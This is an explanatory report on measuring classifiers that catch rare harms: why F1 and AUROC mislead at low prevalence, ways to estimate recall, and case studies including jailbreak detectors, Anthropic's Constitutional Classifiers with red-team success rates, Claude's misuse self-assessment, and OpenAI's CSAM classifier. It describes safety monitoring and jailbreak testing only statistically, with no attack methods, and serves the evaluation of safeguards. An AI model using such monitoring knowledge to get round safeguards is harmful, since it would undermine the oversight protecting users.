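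A false-positive rate set on one dataset may not hold on another. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that use a chat model's internal signals to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the model's refusals. They set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. At those thresholds, a detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat, depending on the chat model.

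The threshold was based on only 200 Dolly prompts, so about ten of them determined where it fell. The true false-positive rate on Dolly could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%, but chance is unlikely to explain 27%. The main cause must be that real users write differently from the Dolly prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues also found that some kinds of attack had a high AUROC but poor recall at a low false-positive rate. They recommend measuring the false-positive rate on realistic traffic and reporting recall separately for each kind of attack.

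Updating the underlying model can also change the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained small classifiers on the internal activations of language models and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced each language model with an updated version but kept the classifier and threshold. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, or from about 10,000 to 151,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts.

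AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any comparison where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. If an update raises every score by the same amount, harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones, but many more harmless prompts exceed the old threshold. Developers who monitored only AUROC would not have noticed the change in the false-positive rate. In the nine comparisons from the first phase of the study, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought that rate back to its target without new labels.

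### From recall and the false-positive rate to precision

The formula that gave the harmful share of each benchmark can also give precision, if we rearrange it:

**P / (1 − P) = π / (1 − π) × R / FPR.**

The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that a message is harmful, multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. For the message classifier, that ratio is 90, so at a prevalence of 0.1% the odds that a flag is right are 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11.

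*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) does the same calculation for a hypothetical defence against callers who impersonate someone with fake video or audio. The next table covers 100,000 interactions, with recall of 90% throughout. The F1 column is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Share that are attacks | False-positive rate | Attacks stopped | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
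|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% | 0.62 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.018 |

The second row has the same rates and prevalence as the message example. The third row shows that cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth raises precision about as much as making attacks ten times as common does. Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision for a range of plausible prevalences, because developers rarely know the true one. They add that a company can raise precision by running a check only where attacks are more likely, such as before large transfers.

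Developers can also use the formula in reverse to find the false-positive rate they need:

FPR = R × π/(1 − π) × (1 − P)/P.

At a prevalence of 0.1%, a classifier with a recall of 0.90 needs a false-positive rate of 0.09% for half of its flags to be correct.

Precision falls slowly at first as prevalence declines. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* finds that the curve of precision against prevalence bends most sharply at a prevalence of √FPR / (√R + √FPR). For the message classifier this is 9.5%, where precision is still 0.90. A developer who tested it at prevalences of 50%, 30% and 10% would see little sign that precision falls to 0.083 at 0.1%.

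Brabec and colleagues also proved that if recall and the false-positive rate are each known to within 10% of their values, the range of possible precisions is at most 0.1 wide at any prevalence. In their example, recall is 0.60, give or take 0.06. If the false-positive rate is 0.1% with a margin of only 0.05 percentage points, the range can be 0.31 wide, because that margin is half of the rate itself.

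### Which question does each number answer?

The next table shows the message classifier's scores on the single-threshold measures discussed so far. The classifier's recall and false-positive rate are the same in both columns, and only the prevalence differs.

| Measure | Question it answers | At 0.1% prevalence | At 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | What share of harmful messages does the classifier catch? | 0.900 | 0.900 |
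| False-positive rate | What share of harmless messages does it flag? | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Balanced accuracy | What is its average success rate on the two classes? | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Precision | What share of flagged messages are harmful? | 0.083 | 0.989 |
| Share flagged | How much of the traffic does it flag? | 0.011 | 0.455 |
| Accuracy | What share of all messages does it label correctly? | 0.990 | 0.945 |
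| F1 | How large is the overlap between harmful and flagged messages, compared with the average size of the two sets? | 0.151 | 0.942 |
| Jaccard index | What share of the messages that are harmful or flagged are both? | 0.082 | 0.891 |
| Kappa | How far does its accuracy exceed chance? | 0.150 | 0.890 |
| MCC | How strongly do its labels correlate with the reference labels? | 0.271 | 0.894 |

Few people outside research would need to know a classifier's F1 score. A user worried about being blocked needs the false-positive rate, a reviewer needs precision and the share of content flagged, and someone who could be harmed by a missed threat needs recall.

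Readers can calculate all ten numbers from recall, the false-positive rate and prevalence, because those three determine the share of messages in each of the four cells. No smaller set would be enough, since the four counts have three degrees of freedom for a given total, as Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022) point out in *Never Mind the Metrics*. F1 could replace recall, but recall is better because readers can combine it directly with the prevalence in their own traffic, whereas F1 depends on the prevalence in the test set.

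Developers also need to state which version of the model they tested and the threshold they used, since recall and the false-positive rate both change with the threshold. AUROC and AUPRC can't be calculated from results at a single threshold. A developer whose customers set their own thresholds would therefore need to publish recall and the false-positive rate at several thresholds, including some where the false-positive rate is well below 1%.

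## How are rare-harm classifiers measured and reported on live traffic?

Developers can measure a classifier's precision on live traffic by checking a few hundred flagged items. Recall is much harder to measure because it depends on harmful items that the classifier let through and nobody has looked at. Developers therefore tend to publish a refusal rate or false-positive rate from live traffic and measure recall on a collection of attacks. Readers usually can't calculate the classifier's F1 on live traffic from these figures.

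### What a random sample can show

The most direct method is to label a random sample of traffic. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 10,000 random messages include only about ten harmful ones. If the classifier catches nine of the ten, its measured recall is 0.90, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.60 to 0.98. Narrowing the margin of error to five percentage points would take about 140 harmful messages, and reviewers would have to label about 140,000 messages to find them.

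The number of harmful messages in the sample also depends on chance, which makes F1 unstable. About 97% of samples this size would contain between 4 and 17 harmful messages. Suppose the message classifier from the first section always caught 90% of the harmful messages and flagged 1% of the harmless ones. Its F1 would be 0.07 in a sample with 4 harmful messages and 0.23 in one with 17. A developer who labelled a new sample each month could see F1 triple without any change in the classifier or the traffic.

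The same sample is large enough to measure the false-positive rate, because nearly all of it is harmless. The message classifier would raise about 100 false alarms, which puts its rate between about 0.8% and 1.2%.

Some classifiers raise no false alarms at all in a test. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none among n harmless items is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after a test with no false alarms,

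**FPR is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.**

Anthropic reports that its classifier for dangerous conversations about nuclear technology caught almost 95% of harmful synthetic exchanges and flagged none of the harmless ones. Zero false alarms on 300 harmless exchanges would still be compatible with a false-positive rate of 1%, or 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% takes 30,000 harmless exchanges without a false alarm. Even then, the limit would apply only to exchanges like the synthetic ones, and real students and engineers may write differently.

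All these intervals assume that the items are independent, but in live traffic they often aren't. One persistent user may send hundreds of versions of the same attack, and the classifier will probably catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A sample with 200 harmful messages from five such users therefore gives little information about how the classifier would handle a sixth user.

### Reviewing only the flagged items

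Many services already have people checking what the classifier flags, so measuring precision takes almost no extra work. In the message example, the classifier flags 10,890 messages out of a million. If reviewers label a random 400 of these, they will find about 33 harmful ones and can estimate that precision is between about 6% and 11%.

The classifier flags 1.089% of all messages, and about 91.7% of those flags are wrong, so it wrongly flags about 1.0% of all messages. When harm is rare, this is almost the same as the false-positive rate.

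The reviewers learn nothing about recall. They can estimate that the classifier caught about 900 harmful messages, but the traffic might have contained 1,000 or 10,000. Recall would be 0.90 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, while the false-positive rate would be 1.00% or 1.01%. F1 would be 0.151 or 0.086. Precision does set an upper limit on F1, which is the value it would have if the classifier had missed nothing:

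F1 ≤ 2P / (1 + P).

Here the limit is 0.153. For a classifier with a precision of 0.70 it would be 0.82, which rules out very little.

A company that runs two classifiers on the same traffic can compare their recall without knowing how many harmful messages it contains. If one flags 900 harmful messages and the other flags 600, the first has 1.5 times the recall of the second.

### Sampling by score

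To estimate recall, reviewers need to check some of the messages that the classifier let through. They can save effort by sampling more heavily from messages with high scores, where missed harm is most likely. They then weight each label by the number of messages it represents.

The invented classifier from the earlier threat example sorts a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, into six bands by score. Suppose reviewers have time to label 3,000 messages and divide them as follows.

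| Score | Messages | Labelled | Found harmful | Weight of each label | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 400 | 100 | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| 0.50 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| 0.20 | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 3,000 | 400 | 20 | 7.5 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 6,000 | 600 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.00003 | 989,200 | 1,600 | 0 | 618 | 0 |

The estimated total is 970 harmful messages. If the service flags the top two bands, the estimates are 0.58 for recall, 0.70 for precision and 0.63 for F1. The true values are 0.56, 0.70 and 0.62. A random sample of 3,000 messages would have contained about three harmful ones.

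Without the weights, the labelled messages would look like a test set with a prevalence of 7%. F1 would be 0.69, which is close to the correct value, but the false-positive rate would be about 90 times too high.

The lowest band is the weak point of this method. Reviewers found nothing harmful in a sample of 1,600 messages, so by the 3/n rule up to 0.19% of the band, or about 1,850 messages, could be harmful. That is nearly twice the estimated number of harmful messages in the other five bands combined. If the band did contain that many, recall would be 0.20 and F1 would be 0.31. The reviewers also had about a 5% chance of picking one of the band's 30 harmful messages. That single label would have counted as 618 messages and cut the estimated recall from 0.58 to 0.35.

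The standard rule in survey statistics is to make the number of labels in each band proportional to the band's size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the band that is harmful. In this example, the rule assigns 73% of the labels to the lowest band, which contains only 3% of the harmful messages. To be 95% confident that this band contains fewer than 100 harmful messages, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 of its messages and find no harmful ones.

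Reviewers don't know p in advance, so they guess it from the classifier's scores. This works badly when the classifier fails on a whole type of harm, such as threats in a language it handles poorly. The classifier gives those messages very low scores, so the rule assigns too few labels to them.

### Using a second detector

Evaluators can also estimate recall without knowing the total number of harmful messages. They run a second detector and check what share of the harmful messages it finds the classifier also flagged. If the second detector finds 500 harmful messages and the classifier flagged 450 of them, the classifier's estimated recall is 0.90. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

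The estimate is accurate only if the classifier catches the messages found by the second detector as often as it catches other harmful messages. Usually, the messages that are easy for one detector to catch are also easy for the other. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 harmful messages are obvious and 400 are disguised, and that the classifier and the second detector each independently catch 95% of the obvious messages and 20% of the disguised ones. Each has a true recall of 0.65. But 570 of the 650 messages that the second detector finds are obvious, so the classifier catches 86% of those 650.

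A second detector that works differently, such as user reports or police investigations, would reduce this bias, but a similar model with a longer prompt might not.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check users' requests to Claude and its answers, and block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They chose thresholds that kept the false-positive rate within set limits, rather than thresholds that maximised F1.

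In a sample of 5,000 live conversations, the classifiers reportedly raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, a net increase of about 19 refusals. Even if the classifiers caused all of them and nothing else changed, the 95% range for the increase would be about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

The figure for blocked attacks comes from a different set of items. Anthropic generated 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude with and without the classifiers. Claude refused 14% by itself and over 95% with the classifiers. The second figure includes attacks that Claude would have refused anyway, so it isn't quite the classifiers' recall. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which happens to be close to the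 overall refusal rate.

With a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.38%, F1 would be 0.33 at a prevalence of 0.1% and 0.05 at 0.01%. But the recall comes from synthetic jailbreaks, while the false-positive rate comes from refusals of real users. People who seek weapons information on the live service may ask plainly, which is easier to catch, or invent attacks that the synthetic prompts didn't cover.

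*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system. A classifier that uses little compute reads Claude's internal activations during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a second model that uses more. The researchers ran the system in "shadow" mode on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, recording its decisions. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, or 500 per million, which is fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges passed to the second model.

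Anthropic's post describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries. This makes little difference to the false-positive rate. Since almost all queries are harmless, that rate is at most about 0.05%, and lower if some of the refusals were correct.

The difference matters a great deal for precision, which would be 0 if all 500 refusals per million were of harmless queries. The paper's main text doesn't give precision or prevalence for live traffic, but precision can't exceed the prevalence divided by the share of queries refused. If ten queries in a million were genuine attempts to get weapons information, at most ten of the 500 refusals could be correct, so precision would be at most 2% and F1 at most 0.04. With 100 such queries in a million, the limits would be 20% and 0.33.

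Anthropic also calls the change from 0.38% to 0.05% an 87% drop. Cunningham and colleagues found that a later version of the original two-classifier design refused only 0.073% of production queries. The new system refused about a third fewer than that version, so most of the 87% drop must have causes other than the new design, such as different thresholds, different traffic or a different way of counting refusals. Two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one (0.038% and 0.036%) but cost much more to run.

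The researchers set the thresholds for these three earlier systems on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, so that each system would refuse 0.1% of them. For the design with a lightweight first stage, they set the second stage's threshold this way. All three systems refused less than 0.1% of production traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues' jailbreak detector exceeded its target of 5%, reaching as much as 27% on real users' prompts. A threshold set on a public data set can therefore miss its target in either direction, and a shadow run is an easy way to find out before users are affected.

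Cunningham and colleagues report how often paid testers found a serious weakness, rather than recall on live attacks. They count an attack as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system (0.005 per thousand) and 13 in 695,000 attempts on the original design (0.019 per thousand).

Sampling error affects these rates too. The new system's rate is based on a single success, so its 95% range runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the original design's rate. If the two systems were equally strong, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time. The calculation treats every attempt as independent, but testers learn from their failures, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The researchers had other evidence, including that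 no tester found an attack on the final system that worked for all eight questions.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

A different Anthropic system looks for misuse of any kind and sends cases to human reviewers. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) follow each of Claude's responses with a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, and whether Claude refused, and gives the conversation a priority score for review.

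On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is itself a prompted language model, so the 78% is recall against another model's labels. As with the fish-counting method, this figure is too high if both models overlook the same disguised requests.

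Suppose the stronger classifier finds 80% of all harmful conversations and all its flags are correct. Self-assessment then catches 78% of that 80%, or 62% of the total, plus an unknown number of those the stronger classifier missed. The true recall of self-assessment could be anywhere from 62% to 82%.

If the stronger classifier also supplies the labels for the false-positive rate, harm that only self-assessment finds is recorded as a false alarm. This is plausible, since Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In a million conversations, a false-positive rate of 1% allows for about 10,000 apparent false alarms, and several hundred of them could be genuine cases.

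Calculating F1 against the stronger classifier's labels would also require knowing what share of conversations that classifier flags. If it flagged 1%, F1 would be 0.56, and if it flagged 0.1%, F1 would be 0.13. In either case, you couldn't tell from F1 that self-assessment performs better on the serious cases, because F1 counts a minor violation and an attempted cyberattack as one item each. The separate recall for high-priority conversations is therefore more useful to a review team.

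### OpenAI's image classifier

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images, including images that nobody has identified before. Its *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has separate sections on offline evaluation, online evaluation and how to understand precision in the online results. In *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), ROOST, which makes free moderation software, calls the card the first for a CSAM classifier and says it explains why precision can look very different on real traffic than on a held-out test set.

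Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the main result on users' images. OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would find about as many abusive images as its older one but raise 48% fewer flags, each about twice as likely to be correct. These figures are consistent, because getting the same number of correct flags from 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1/0.52, or about 1.92.

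This kind of comparison works even when prevalence is unknown. Both classifiers ran on the same images, so equal numbers of true positives mean equal recall. The comparison doesn't show whether that recall is 0.95 or 0.40, or how many of the flags are correct. The effect on F1 depends on both recall and precision, as two invented cases with a recall of 0.90 show.

| | Older tool's precision | New tool's precision | Older tool's F1 | New tool's F1 | Fall in false alarms |
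|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong flags | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 53% |
| Half the flags correct | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 96% |

In either case, false alarms fall by more than 48%, because all the flags that disappear are false. That is a considerable benefit for reviewers, who have to look at these images.

Newsroom America also reports results from three companies that tested the classifier early. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is precision at a high threshold. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is recall for one type of image. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends partly on the company's rules for banning people. Combining the 72% and 90% would give an F1 of 0.80, but this would not describe any real service because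 the two figures come from different companies and different sets of images.

*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, by five outside experts (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), praises the card's detail on the trade-off between precision and recall, which helps organisations decide where to set thresholds and when to involve human reviewers. The five are not entirely detached, since one of them, Camille François, is from ROOST, which worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to its software, and she and two of the others had called for such cards earlier in the year.

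That earlier article in Tech Policy Press explains why a user needs more than a single score. Some detectors are trained on actual abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. The second kind can miss abuse when the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit, so two detectors with the same overall score may miss different children.

Rodriguez and colleagues highlight a large gap in recall between racial groups. The main signal flagged 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those in the other groups. Its miss rate was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as high for images tagged as Black. The test had only 100 such images, so chance could shift the 61.3% by about ten points, too little to close the gap.

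This difference would barely affect an overall F1. Suppose a tenth of the abuse images belong to the group with a recall of 0.613, the rest have a recall of 0.87, and precision is 0.90. F1 is 0.87, compared with 0.88 if every group had the higher recall. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their developers don't publish model cards.

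The next table summarises the headline figures for the four systems. A dash means that they don't include the measure.

| System | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Prevalence | Can readers calculate F1 on live traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | About 0.95, on synthetic attacks | About 0.38% or less, on live traffic | – | – | No |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | – | 0.05% or less, on live traffic | – | – | No |
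| Self-assessment | 0.78, against another classifier | 1% | – | – | No |
| OpenAI's image classifier | Roughly equal to the older tool's | – | About twice the older tool's | – | No |

Prevalence is missing from every row. Companies may not know it, since estimating it requires the same labels as estimating recall. Public statistics don't provide it either. ROOST warns that figures from child-safety hotlines reflect how much companies detect and report, so they can rise when detection improves even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

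### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish transparency reports that include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation tools, along with the tools' purposes and any safeguards. Most services must report at least once a year, and small companies are generally exempt. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months and break the accuracy figures down by official language. The law covers services that carry other people's content, so it is less clear how far it applies to a chatbot's classifiers.

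The Act doesn't define accuracy or rate of error, and the terms could refer to several very different numbers. Suppose a platform uses the message classifier to remove posts automatically, and 2% of the users whose harmless posts it removes complain and get them back.

| Possible meaning of "rate of error" | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of removals that were wrong | 91.7% |
| Share of harmful posts left up | 10% |
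| Share of removals reversed after a complaint | 1.8% |
| Share of all posts that the classifier got wrong | 1.0% |
| Share of harmless posts removed | 1.0% |

The reversal rate is the easiest measure to collect, because platforms must count complaints and reversals anyway, but it is one of the least informative. Harmful posts that stay up don't affect it. Here it is about a fiftieth of the share of removals that were actually wrong, and a platform could lower it further by making complaints harder to file.

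The requirement to report by language makes sense, since a classifier trained mainly on English may do much worse in Maltese, but it multiplies the number of posts a platform has to label. With 400 labels per language, a platform could measure precision in all 24 official EU languages by checking 9,600 removed posts. To measure recall to within five points from random samples at a prevalence of 0.1%, it would have to label more than three million posts.
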